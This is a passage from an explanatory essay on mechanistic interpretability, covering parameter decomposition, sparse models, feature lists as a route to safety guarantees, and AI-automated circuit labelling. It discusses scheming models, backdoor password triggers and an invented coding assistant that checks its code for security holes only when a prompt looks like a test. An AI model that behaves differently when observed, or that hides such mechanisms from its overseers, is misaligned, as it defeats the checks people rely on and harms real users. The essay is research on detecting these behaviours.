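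There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) train for a sum in which as few subcomponents as possible matter on any given input. They also require the rest to be irrelevant. The output should stay about the same even when an adversarial optimisation procedure switches those subcomponents partly or fully on, in whatever combination does the most damage.

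The method split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Accuracy fell considerably when the model used only the subcomponents marked as important. It then predicted text about as well as the original model had after roughly a tenth of its training.

The method has a clear advantage for building an index. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times the original capacity, they found between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents in regular use each time. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary, so there is no natural number of entries.

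Bushnaq and colleagues also show that a small circuit can be misleading. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59 after "lost". A circuit of six subcomponents raises this to 0.90. It has two readable pathways, one that carries the information that "princess" is female and one that responds to the verb by promoting a pronoun. It also works if "lady" replaces "princess". But when the adversary could switch on subcomponents outside the circuit, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005, because the six subcomponents cannot suppress other computations that would produce a different answer. A circuit that held up better against the adversary, at 0.44, needed 150 subcomponents, and the researchers did not try to understand all of it.

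This matters because a reader of a long explanation has to combine entries. Suppose that the set S₁ explains the model's output on one input, x₁, and S₂ explains it on another. If the entries are to add up to an account of both, running the model with all the parts in either set must still give the right output on x₁:

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

and likewise for the second input. A decomposition with a separate made-up component for every input would fail this test, because the components would interfere with one another. The adversarial training is meant to rule that out. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, though. Their decomposition survives about 20 steps of the adversary's search reasonably well and breaks down completely by 160.

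### Models with fewer connections

OpenAI researchers instead trained new models to be easier to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of the weights to zero, in the extreme case all but about one in a thousand, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it well with the rest of the model held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

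One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues counted only 41 connections between these components and the rest of the network. Someone who started at this circuit and followed every connection would have few irrelevant ones to rule out.

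Other circuits are harder to trace. One circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. Its main components have 283 connections, and parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could follow it without examples of the task. They needed about a day of work to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable (2026)* examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be as capable as frontier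 models. They suggest training a sparse model to mirror a large one on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those that involve deception. Their early attempts to mirror a small ordinary model worked on two simple tasks.

| Work | Model | Size of one circuit | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | 8 billion parameters | about 200 neurons (verb agreement) | almost none of the preference for the right verb |
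| Shilov and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | 6 neurons (vowel after "an") | average change of 0.08 in the probability of the first choice |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million parameters | 150 subcomponents ("her") | probability falls from 0.59 to 0.44 under attack |
| Gao and colleagues | up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 12 nodes, 9 connections (closing quotation mark) | little on the task, but training costs 100 to 1,000 times more |

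The circuit sizes are not directly comparable, because Shilov and colleagues' six neurons replace the MLPs in only six layers, while the 200 neurons for verb agreement replace the MLPs of the whole model. None of these circuits does anything more complicated than choose a word or a punctuation mark, and the most readable ones are in models far too small to be dangerous. Balsam expects researchers to use different methods for different parts of a network. If so, an index would also have to connect entries of different kinds.

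### The cathedral and its stones

Even a perfect index of parts might not explain the whole. In an online discussion of interpretability, one commenter compared the approach to cataloguing a Gothic cathedral's stones, beams, hinges and coloured glass. However neatly the catalogue was arranged, it is hard to see how a reader could work out the building's design from it, or discover that the roof needs flying buttresses. The commenter also borrowed an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which a strange metal gadget in an antique shop makes no sense until the shopkeeper says it is an olive pitter. The purpose of each part then becomes clear.

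One of the most organ-like structures reported in a language model supports this objection, because researchers found it by starting from a function. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) was inspired by a neuroscience theory that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialised systems. The researchers looked for activity patterns in Claude that make it more likely to say a particular word later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. It can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, and it makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity.

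When researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. The J-space would be a very useful heading in an index to a long explanation, and it was not found by sorting features.

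Olah's essay responds to this kind of objection by arguing that low-level facts are mainly a foundation for checking claims about larger structures. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms and programmers rarely think in machine instructions, but both can go down to that level to settle a question. Without this check, people can easily confirm a plausible idea about a network by mistake. Suppose someone expects an image classifier to contain a dog-head detector and tests an early layer for one. The test may succeed even if that layer only detects snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well.

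The J-space shows how the two approaches can work together. The idea of a broadcasting hub came from neuroscience, and it implies that unusually many of the network's components should be wired to read from and write to the hub. Anthropic checked this and found that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary patterns, about a hundred times as many in some parts of the network.

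I think Olah is right about what a catalogue is for, but he concedes a significant limitation. A catalogue can show that a flying buttress carries no weight only after someone has proposed the buttress. It therefore helps less with structures that nobody has thought of, including dangerous combinations of individually harmless parts.

### How to test an index

To test whether people can navigate an explanation, researchers could give a reader the index, a question about the model and a set of new inputs, but no way to run the model. They would measure whether the reader found the relevant entries, how many irrelevant ones they opened, and how well they then predicted the model's behaviour, especially its mistakes. A second reader would get only examples of the model's past behaviour, and a third would get the same index with its labels shuffled. If the first reader did no better than the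 others, the index would be useless, even if its entries looked sensible.

None of the studies above ran such a test, but some did parts of it. Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict errors. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, while stray open brackets in a comment before the list should make it close too many. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A navigable explanation should make successful predictions like these routine, but the people who made them had already spent about a day on the circuit and did not have to find it in an index.

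Shilov and colleagues checked one of their entries, the "an" group, for both accuracy and coverage. Of the 20,339 passages on which the full group passed their tests, 99.7% ended in "an". They also sampled 8,000 passages ending in "an", whether or not the group was active, and removing the group's six core neurons disrupted the prediction on most of them. The exceptions included set expressions such as "to give you an example". An index needs both checks because an entry can be right wherever it applies and still miss most of the cases a reader would expect it to cover. Shilov and colleagues say such checking is hard to do on a large scale because most behaviours have less definite boundaries than the use of "an".

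A fair test would also include questions that the index can't answer. With coverage of around a tenth, most searches should find nothing, and a reader who took that to mean the model does nothing of interest there would be badly misled. Some of the new inputs should be chosen by someone trying to make the explanation fail. The six-part circuit for "her" would have passed an easier test, since it gave the right answer for "lady" as well as "princess".

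## Could a complete list of a model's features rule out dangerous behaviour?

An incomplete index can help someone find a dangerous mechanism, but it can't show that a model has none, because one might be missing from the index. Enumerative safety is the hope that researchers could list every feature of a model, check each one, and conclude that the model will never behave in certain dangerous ways, whatever the input. Anthropic researchers set out the idea in a 2022 paper on superposition in toy models. Olah restated it in 2023 as a "north star" for their research, but called it vague and highly speculative and said there was a significant chance it wouldn't work.

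### From a sample to a list

A developer would like to be able to say that a model will never manipulate its users. Let X be the set of all possible inputs, and let H(x) mean that the model does the harmful thing on input x. The claim is then:

for every x in X, not H(x)

Testing covers only a sample of a model's possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. If testers try a million randomly chosen prompts and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about three in a million prompts of that kind. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The test also gives no guarantee about other kinds of prompts. Olah points out that machine learning normally deals with averages over a known range of inputs, while safety depends on the worst case, possibly on inputs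 unlike any in training. He suggests that perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, which would make the problem easier, though it is unclear how to define them.

A complete set of features would offer something finite to check instead. Call the set F, and let D(f) mean that feature f is dangerous. The argument needs three premises:

- Completeness: everything the model computes, on any input, uses features in F.
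- Legibility: a checker can correctly judge D(f) for every f in F.
- Composition: whenever H(x) is true, at least one feature active on x is dangerous.

If all three hold and the checker finds no dangerous feature, then H(x) is false for every x. This approach is appealing partly because the checker doesn't have to guess what might go wrong, so a full list could reveal hazards that nobody had thought to test for.

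Almost any capable model would fail this simple version of the check. A model that can summarise a spy novel or warn someone about a scam has to represent deception somehow. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) describes features in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, unsafe code and criminal information. These features affect the model's output in ways that match their labels. But the paper warns that their existence alone should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. The danger depends on when the features activate and which circuits they belong to.

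The 2022 proposal anticipated this and included more subtle claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain specified circuits. These claims are much more sensible to check, but they lose some of the simplicity that made the list attractive, because a checker needs a complete account of the connections as well as the features.

### What the list would leave out

Nobody has a complete list of a large language model's features. Even Anthropic's 30-million-feature transcoder left large gaps. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic was training transcoders with tens of millions of features and might eventually need billions. Labelling a billion features at ten words each would take ten billion words.

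Adding more features may not be enough, because researchers obtain features by training an autoencoder or transcoder on a sample of text. If a feature is active on one token in ten billion and the sample has a billion tokens, there is about a 90% chance that the feature never appears in the sample. Nothing in training would then lead the autoencoder to learn it. An extreme case would be a feature that is active only on a secret password that switches on bad behaviour. With current methods, then, safety claims based on the list still depend on a sample, which the list was meant to avoid.

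Another problem is that larger dictionaries tend to split features, so the list has no obvious end. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) records a debate about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris were sceptical of the field, while Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, defended it. Nanda expected deception to split into many small, subtle features that shade into ordinary reasoning about other people. A checker would have to decide whether each of these features counted as deception or only tact, possibly for thousands of them.

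Greenblatt described a similar difficulty with truth. Suppose someone wants the feature that tracks whether the model considers a statement true, rather than whether people believe it. The search might return 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear boundary between the real ones and the rest. Even with a complete list, the checker would not know which ones to use.

Labels can also be accurate but leave out most of what a component does. A well-known example is the induction head, a kind of attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Shlegeris guessed that a program strictly following this rule would recover perhaps 10–20% of what such heads contribute to the model's predictions, and Greenblatt said this fitted their earlier experiments. Nanda's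 best counterexample was a head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that makes the model less likely to repeat certain words from earlier in the text. Restricting the head to roughly this behaviour preserved 77% of its contribution, but a more specific account preserved only 30–40%. Similarly, a neuron that is active on French text might do something much more particular than detect French. A safety check that relies on labels could miss dangerous behaviour in the unexplained part of a component, just as it could if the component were missing from the list.

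### Are these the model's own variables?

Completeness also requires the features to be the quantities the model computes with. Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on the parameter decomposition described above, argued in a comment on the debate that sparse autoencoders might instead find quantities the model doesn't compute with.

Suppose a model draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". These labels would all match the activity, but the later layers use only the fifty numbers, not the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the numbers to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

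This is a serious problem for enumeration because a checker could go through every animal on the list, find no unicorn, and wrongly conclude that the model can't draw one. The list would include every animal in the sample but miss nearly everything the model could draw.

There is some evidence that autoencoder features reflect more than patterns in the data. Sam Marks reported an experiment he ran with Aaron Mueller and David Bau on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They trained autoencoders on the normal model and on a copy with random weights, which had learned nothing. The features from the random copy were mostly meaningless, and the best only detected single words. Two autoencoders trained separately on the normal model found features with a similarity score above 0.95, while features from the normal and random models scored below about 0.3. So the features depend on what the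 model has learned. This doesn't show that the model uses them as its variables, because Bushnaq's drawing model would also have to learn its fifty numbers.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the example fitted language models poorly. The drawing model does one thing on every input, whereas a language model does a huge number of things, but only about one at a time, and doesn't have room for a separate set of variables for each. An autoencoder with a limited dictionary also doesn't have room for a thousand animal entries if it has to cover Latin grammar and computer code too, so it may use shared variables such as size and furriness. This is a good reason to expect autoencoders to do better on language models than on Bushnaq's example. But it applies only if the dictionary is small relative to the number of tasks, and enumerative safety requires a dictionary large enough to include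 every feature.

### The last two per cent

Greenblatt argued that explaining 90% of a powerful model could still leave out everything that makes it dangerous, because weak models already achieve most of the performance of strong ones.

The usual measure of performance here is loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Let B be the loss of a crude baseline that only knows how common each word is, M the loss of the model, and E the loss when the explanation stands in for the model. Coverage is then the share of the improvement over the baseline that the explanation preserves:

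coverage = (B − E) / (B − M)

A weaker model with loss W, used in place of the explanation, would "cover" (B − W) / (B − M) of the stronger model. An explanation with lower coverage predicts text worse than the weaker model does, so it might describe only abilities that the weaker model already had. Greenblatt estimated this threshold at about 98% for GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, and said the figure needed checking.

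OpenAI has since published numbers that allow a rough check. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. It does not give a baseline, but the choice of baseline hardly changes the answer. Random guessing among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5, and the table also shows results for a much stronger baseline with a loss of 5.

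| Stronger model | Weaker model | Threshold if B = 5 | Threshold if B = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Model with mathematical breakthroughs | GPT-4 | 96.5% | 98.6% |
| Model with mathematical breakthroughs | GPT-3.5 | 94.6% | 97.9% |

Greenblatt's estimate holds up well, although OpenAI measured loss on its own code and Greenblatt had web text in mind. The last row shows that an explanation could cover 94% of a model that does original mathematics and still predict text less well than the model behind the first ChatGPT.

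Loss is also an imperfect measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length before answering, which loss does not capture. This strengthens the argument, because if two models have nearly the same loss, even 99.9% coverage could miss the whole difference between them.

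### Replies to the coverage argument

Nanda found the argument compelling but doubted that explanations need 99% coverage to be useful. GPT-4 is probably much better than GPT-3.5 in a few cases, where it gets something right that GPT-3.5 gets wrong, rather than one per cent better at everything. If so, researchers could study those cases directly. A commenter, Arthur Conmy, made the same point about narrow tasks, where performance across all text doesn't matter.

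Greenblatt accepted this in principle. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that solved 40% would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacked. Shlegeris proposed a version of this as a research project, in which researchers would use an explanation of a large model to bring a small model 80% of the way to the large model's score. But both expected it to fail with the methods of the time. Writing a correct program takes many steps, and an explanation that gets each step slightly wrong may not solve any of the problems.

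This reply helps most when the dangerous ability is known. A developer worried about hacking can compare two models on hacking tasks and explain the difference. The approach is much less useful for scheming, since a scheming model may behave just like an honest one on every task in the comparison. Greenblatt also considered explaining only the safety-relevant components to a 98% standard, but thought this would be very hard without understanding the others.

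Nanda also objected that the measurement may be unfair to the explanation. Replacing one component can disturb the rest of the model even if the explanation is right. For instance, two attention heads may partly cancel each other out, so changing one exposes the other's effect. Shlegeris was not persuaded and asked why the loss of performance didn't just show that the explanation was wrong. Greenblatt was willing to let researchers retrain the rest of the model around the explanation, which would remove some of the disturbance. But the retrained parts could also compensate for what the explanation lacks, so a good score would need careful interpretation.

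John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, who also commented on the debate, disagreed about whether better tools will reach 99%. Wentworth thought current methods were primitive and that researchers should keep working on the unexplained remainder until little was left. Shah replied that explaining the remainder with existing methods means including a large fraction of the model, so the explanation is no longer sparse, and he suspected that models really are that messy. Neither had direct evidence about what future methods could do, and the large unexplained remainders in more recent work don't settle the question.

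### Confidence without a threshold

Shlegeris wanted very high coverage but doubted that an explanation becomes good enough at a single point. The strength of a clean result as evidence of safety depends on how much more likely it is from a safe model than from a dangerous one, and this can rise gradually with coverage.

Roger Dearnaley shows in a comment how a partial list could be enough. Suppose scheming changes at least 1% of a model's circuits, and a checker can recognise an affected circuit. The chance of examining 300 random circuits without finding an affected one is then at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With 500 circuits, it is under 1%.

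The calculation depends heavily on the 1% figure. If scheming affected ten circuits out of a million, a random sample of 500 would include one only about 0.5% of the time. Even an explanation that covered 90% of the circuits could miss all ten if they were clustered in the unexplained 10%. There is no reason to expect the unexplained parts to be a random selection, since current tools have the most trouble with rare and unusual inputs. Greenblatt similarly cautioned that the answer depends on how researchers choose the components and how many of them would look suspicious.

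Greenblatt thought that even if interpretability went well, it probably wouldn't reduce Greenblatt's estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. For someone who starts with a 10% probability, a tenfold reduction in the odds brings it down to about 1.1%. That would be very valuable evidence, but it wouldn't rule scheming out. Nanda was more hopeful about the field as a whole, but was also pessimistic about enumerative safety and thought it would need something like 99.9% coverage.

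Researchers can't easily find out how much a clean result should count, because they have no confirmed schemers to practise on and would have to make their own. Shlegeris saw a dilemma in this. If the people who build the test models can use only simple training methods, the scheming may be easier to find than scheming that arises naturally. If they can use any method, they can design models to defeat the tools, and the scheming may be harder to find than any that training would produce by itself.

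### Two harmless features

Greenblatt argued that even if every feature were on the list and had an accurate label, this would not rule out scheming. The explanation would be a huge program in which each variable made sense and had roughly the expected effect when someone changed it. Unforeseen interactions between the variables could still add up to scheming, unless the program had a very clean internal organisation, which Greenblatt thought very unlikely. A textbook chapter, *Critiques of Interpretability*, makes the related objection that danger often comes from high-level behaviour, which a search for risky individual features can miss.

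A small invented example shows how this could happen. A coding assistant has a feature t, which is 1 when a prompt looks like a test and 0 otherwise. Another feature, s, makes the model check its code for security holes before answering. Let r be 1 when the user has asked for code, and suppose that the model computes s like this:

s = max(0, r + t − 1)

If a prompt asks for code and looks like a test, s is 1 and the model checks its work, so it passes every security test. If the prompt doesn't look like a test, as when a real customer asks for the same code, t is 0, so s is 0 and the model returns the code unchecked.

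Neither feature would worry a reviewer. Recognising tests helps the model assist students with exam questions, and a safety team wants the model to check for security holes. No deception feature is involved. The fault is in the −1, which makes the security check depend on both conditions.

Someone who examined this pair would notice the problem. But a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and 30 million features form 450 trillion. At one second per pair, 10,000 AI agents working in parallel would need about a year and seven months to check every pair from the million features. If the harm required three features, they would have 167 quadrillion combinations to check, which would take more than 500,000 years.

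Most of those combinations never matter, because few features are active at once. Anthropic's largest transcoder has 235 active features per token, which form only about 27,500 pairs. A checker could record which pairs occur and ignore the rest. But the record comes from a sample of inputs, and the pair that matters may never have occurred in that sample.

The interaction could also be spread across many small connections. Instead of one feature for tests, the model might have 200 features for weak clues, such as placeholder names or unusually tidy instructions, each with a connection of 0.005 to the security check. When all the clues are present, the connections add up to 1 and have the same effect as t. Because each connection looks unimportant, a checker who ignored small ones would remove the whole mechanism from the explanation. Greenblatt expected imperfect understanding to be most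 harmful when many small effects combine, as they do here, or when an effect passes through several steps.

### Real connections and accidental ones

Even listing the connections between features is difficult, because superposition affects the weights as well as the features themselves. It creates accidental connections, which Olah and colleagues call "interference weights". The model computes with them, but they don't help it, and training would remove them if there were room to keep the features apart.

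Olah and colleagues studied this in toy models, the simplest of which packs 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points. Connections that served a purpose appeared in both copies, while accidental ones differed. Comparing copies can therefore separate the two kinds in principle, but nobody is going to train a frontier model twice to do this. In a more realistic toy model, useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so keeping only the large ones was not safe. A more principled test is to remove each connection and see whether the model gets worse, but n features have about n² connections, so this is unworkable for a large model. The researchers also tried measures that take less computation, such as how often a connection has an effect and how large the effect is on average. Early results were promising when they gave more weight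 to the connections that mattered most.

Whether a safety check can ignore interference depends on which danger it is meant to rule out. A scheming model would need a working mechanism, which training would presumably have built from useful connections. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that interference matters much less for this kind of danger, though they are not fully convinced. But an outside attacker could exploit an accidental connection as easily as a useful one. A list of the useful connections might therefore support the claim that a model does not scheme, but not the claim that it is harmless on every input.

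### What kind of organisation would help

Greenblatt's objection has an exception for programs with a very clean internal organisation. It is worth asking how clean that would have to be.

Suppose a million features fell into 1,000 groups of 1,000, and each group affected the others only through five variables. There would be about 500 million pairs of features within the groups and 12.5 million pairs among the 5,000 shared variables, roughly a thousandth of the original 500 billion pairs. A checker could study one group at a time, record everything that group can pass to the others, and then ignore its internal details.

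This still leaves combinations of three or more. To rule those out, a checker would need rules that hold however the parts combine. Security engineers design some software this way. If only one component can send payments, and it rejects any payment without a valid authorisation, no interaction among the other components can send an unauthorised payment, so the engineer doesn't have to list those interactions. A similar guarantee for a neural network would require proving that every path to the dangerous output goes through a particular group of features, and that the group applies its rule on every input.

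Ordinary language models are not built like this. Any feature may affect almost anything in later layers, and the evidence that their features form separate groups is weak. Even if such groups exist, 99% separation may not be enough, because a small amount of influence between groups can carry a single instruction. Small errors also ruined some of the compact proofs.

Wentworth suggested looking for boundaries before trying to understand what is inside them. If a small set of variables almost completely determines some part of the model's behaviour, a researcher can rule out the influence of everything else, including parts that nobody has explained. Wentworth considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard, with many more nines where a lot of information is involved. Shah answered that interpretability researchers were already looking for such small sets and that the hard part was finding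 them.

I find Wentworth's suggestion more promising than a longer list of features, because it could help us make progress on understanding how features combine before the list is complete. But it depends on models having such boundaries, and nobody has yet found one in a large language model that is tight enough to rule out scheming.

### Where the two sides stand

Anthropic's researchers still aim to analyse whole models but have narrowed their immediate claims. By July 2025, Olah and colleagues had described interference as possibly the main obstacle to analysing a whole model at once, and had turned to attribution graphs largely to avoid it. They still held that the most ambitious version of interpretability requires analysing the whole model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses the hope that safety-relevant features will eventually help ensure that models are safe, but it does not claim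 that a list of them could do so.

Nanda has moved further from the idea, publishing an essay titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* in May 2025. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained that the Google DeepMind team had dropped the goal of complete reverse engineering in favour of work it can test on current models. One reason was a case at Anthropic in which a simple adjustment to activations had worked better than more complicated methods for dealing with a model that recognises when it is being tested.

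Charbel-Raphaël argued in 2023 that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially when countering deceptive models. Greenblatt was less critical, and thought the field deserved some funding. Greenblatt also considered it somewhat plausible that researchers could confidently rule things out without explaining everything. People already do this to some extent when they read a model's written reasoning, which can show that certain kinds of bad planning are unlikely even though nobody understands most of the computation behind it. Greenblatt wanted researchers to test as soon as possible whether feature lists could do the same.

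## How much of circuit analysis can AI do today?

Nobody could label 30 million features by hand, let alone check how they combine, so AI will have to do most of the work on any long explanation of a large model. To explain even one attribution graph, someone has to label the features, find the circuit, group the parts that do the same job, describe what each group does, and test that description by intervening on the model. For the Dallas diagram, software traced the graph, and people did the grouping, naming and most of the testing. By late 2026, AI systems could attempt all five steps, though they were much better at some than at others.

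### Labelling features

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had one language model read passages on which a neuron was active and write a description of the neuron. A second model, the simulator, used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token. The description scored higher the more closely the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues later extended automatic labelling to millions of autoencoder features and tested the labels in simpler ways, such as asking a model to pick out the passages that match a label.

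AI now does nearly all of this step at low cost. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) measured a cost of $0.0002 per label with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. At that price, 30 million labels would cost about $6,000.

A label written in one go from a few passages is often too broad or wrong. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system of AI agents that treats labels as hypotheses to test. For each candidate description, an agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the target model. The system ranks the candidates on seven measures, including how well another model can use the description to sort passages and how much the feature's activity differs between the two sets of prompts. It then checks where the best candidates did badly and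 proposes new ones. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, the system reports both and flags the feature as having more than one meaning.

One feature in a Gemma 2 model had the label "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology and troubleshooting. Prompts written to fit that label activated the feature no more than control prompts did. After a few rounds, the agent settled on a new description, informal French in discussions of technology. Activations on prompts written to fit this description differed from those on their controls by about 2.5 standard deviations.

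Experiments can clearly correct a bad label, but the overall results don't show that they usually do. A refined description scored best for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the refining, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four refined descriptions competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a refined one would win 80% of the time, so Gemini and Claude did about as well as chance and GPT-4o mini did worse. The tests are also noisy. Two descriptions of the French feature had almost the same meaning, yet one scored a difference of 2.2 standard deviations and the other −0.7, presumably because the agent had written different prompts for them.

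Refining a label took 13 calls to the language model, about three minutes, and $0.006. Refining labels for 30 million features would cost roughly $180,000, or an estimated $3.7 million with the more capable GPT-5.4. A large AI company could easily afford either.

### Finding the circuit

Software does this step, mostly without a language model. Researchers used to choose each intervention themselves, which is how Kevin Wang and colleagues found a well-known circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of the process with a program that goes through a model's connections and removes those the behaviour doesn't depend on. The program has to test each connection, so later methods instead estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a component's activity changed slightly.

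Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use a gradient method on raw MLP neurons. If a is a neuron's activation and y is the sum of the model's scores for its five likeliest next tokens, the neuron's importance is:

importance = a × ∂y/∂a

The program keeps neurons whose importance is above 0.5% of y. It traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems in Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four graphics processors.

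People still choose the behaviour and the prompts, and those choices can largely determine what an agent finds. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also have an agent that looks for features more active on one set of prompts than on others. They tried it on the weight-sparse Python model in which Gao and colleagues had spent about a day working out a circuit for closing quotation marks. In under two minutes, the agent found two of the four neurons in that circuit. But Marin-Llobet and Ferrando had supplied 16 categories of prompts, including separate ones for single and double quotation marks. One of the missing neurons responds to both kinds of mark, so comparing those two categories could not reveal it.

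A traced graph still has to be interpreted. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that handle images as well as text, software builds and prunes the graph, and human experts then work out the final circuit. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that the manual work takes one to two researcher-hours per graph.

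### Grouping the parts

AI can now sort features into supernodes in at least two ways. ADAG groups neurons by what they do in the circuit, while Patel and colleagues have a language model group features by their labels.

ADAG gives each neuron a profile made of two lists. One records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The other records how much the neuron raises or lowers the model's score for each candidate next token. For a neuron with activation a, an input token xᵢ and a candidate with score yⱼ, the entries are:

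input effect = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output effect = a · ∂yⱼ/∂a

These lists include the effects of distant words, which people can easily miss when they look at the word where a neuron is active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activity only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

To compare two neurons, the program measures how similar their input lists are (A) and how similar their output lists are (B), counting negative similarity as zero. It then combines the two:

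similarity = 2AB / (A + B)

The result is high only if A and B are both high. Two neurons that respond to "Dallas" would be grouped separately if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. The program averages the similarities over all prompts on which both neurons appear, and a standard clustering algorithm divides the neurons into supernodes. A person has to choose the number of supernodes, which was 64 for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition. With 64 supernodes, almost no pairs of neurons in the same supernode had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% of pairs under a simpler clustering method.

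Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, for everything. It labels each feature from five passages and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and then groups the labels in three passes:

1. It reads the labels of the 50 most influential features and proposes named supernodes.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to a supernode, starts a new one in rare cases, or leaves the feature out.
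3. It merges supernodes that mean the same thing, moves misplaced features and drops supernodes that seem irrelevant.

In each pass it also receives the prompt and the target model's three most likely next tokens. Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In the feature test, an AI judge reads a description of a supernode and picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to it, so guessing would score 10%. In the passage test, the judge picks the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features, so guessing would score 50%.

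| Who did the grouping | Features grouped per graph | Supernodes per graph | Feature test | Passage test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini did about as well as people on the passage test and much better on the feature test. The feature test probably favours GPT-5 mini, because it sorted the features by the same kind of description that the judge reads. People also consider where a feature is in the graph and what it connects to, but GPT-5 mini is not given this information.

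The method costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with nearly 600. Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two of the other three, the graph had features for the intermediate state or country, but GPT-5 mini left them out. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Doubling the activity of these supernodes made the right answer more likely, and setting their activity to zero made that answer less likely.

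The groupings were less complete for the same model's raw neurons. GPT-5 mini placed only 22% of them in supernodes, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a question about Burlington, the neuron graph had no supernode for Vermont.

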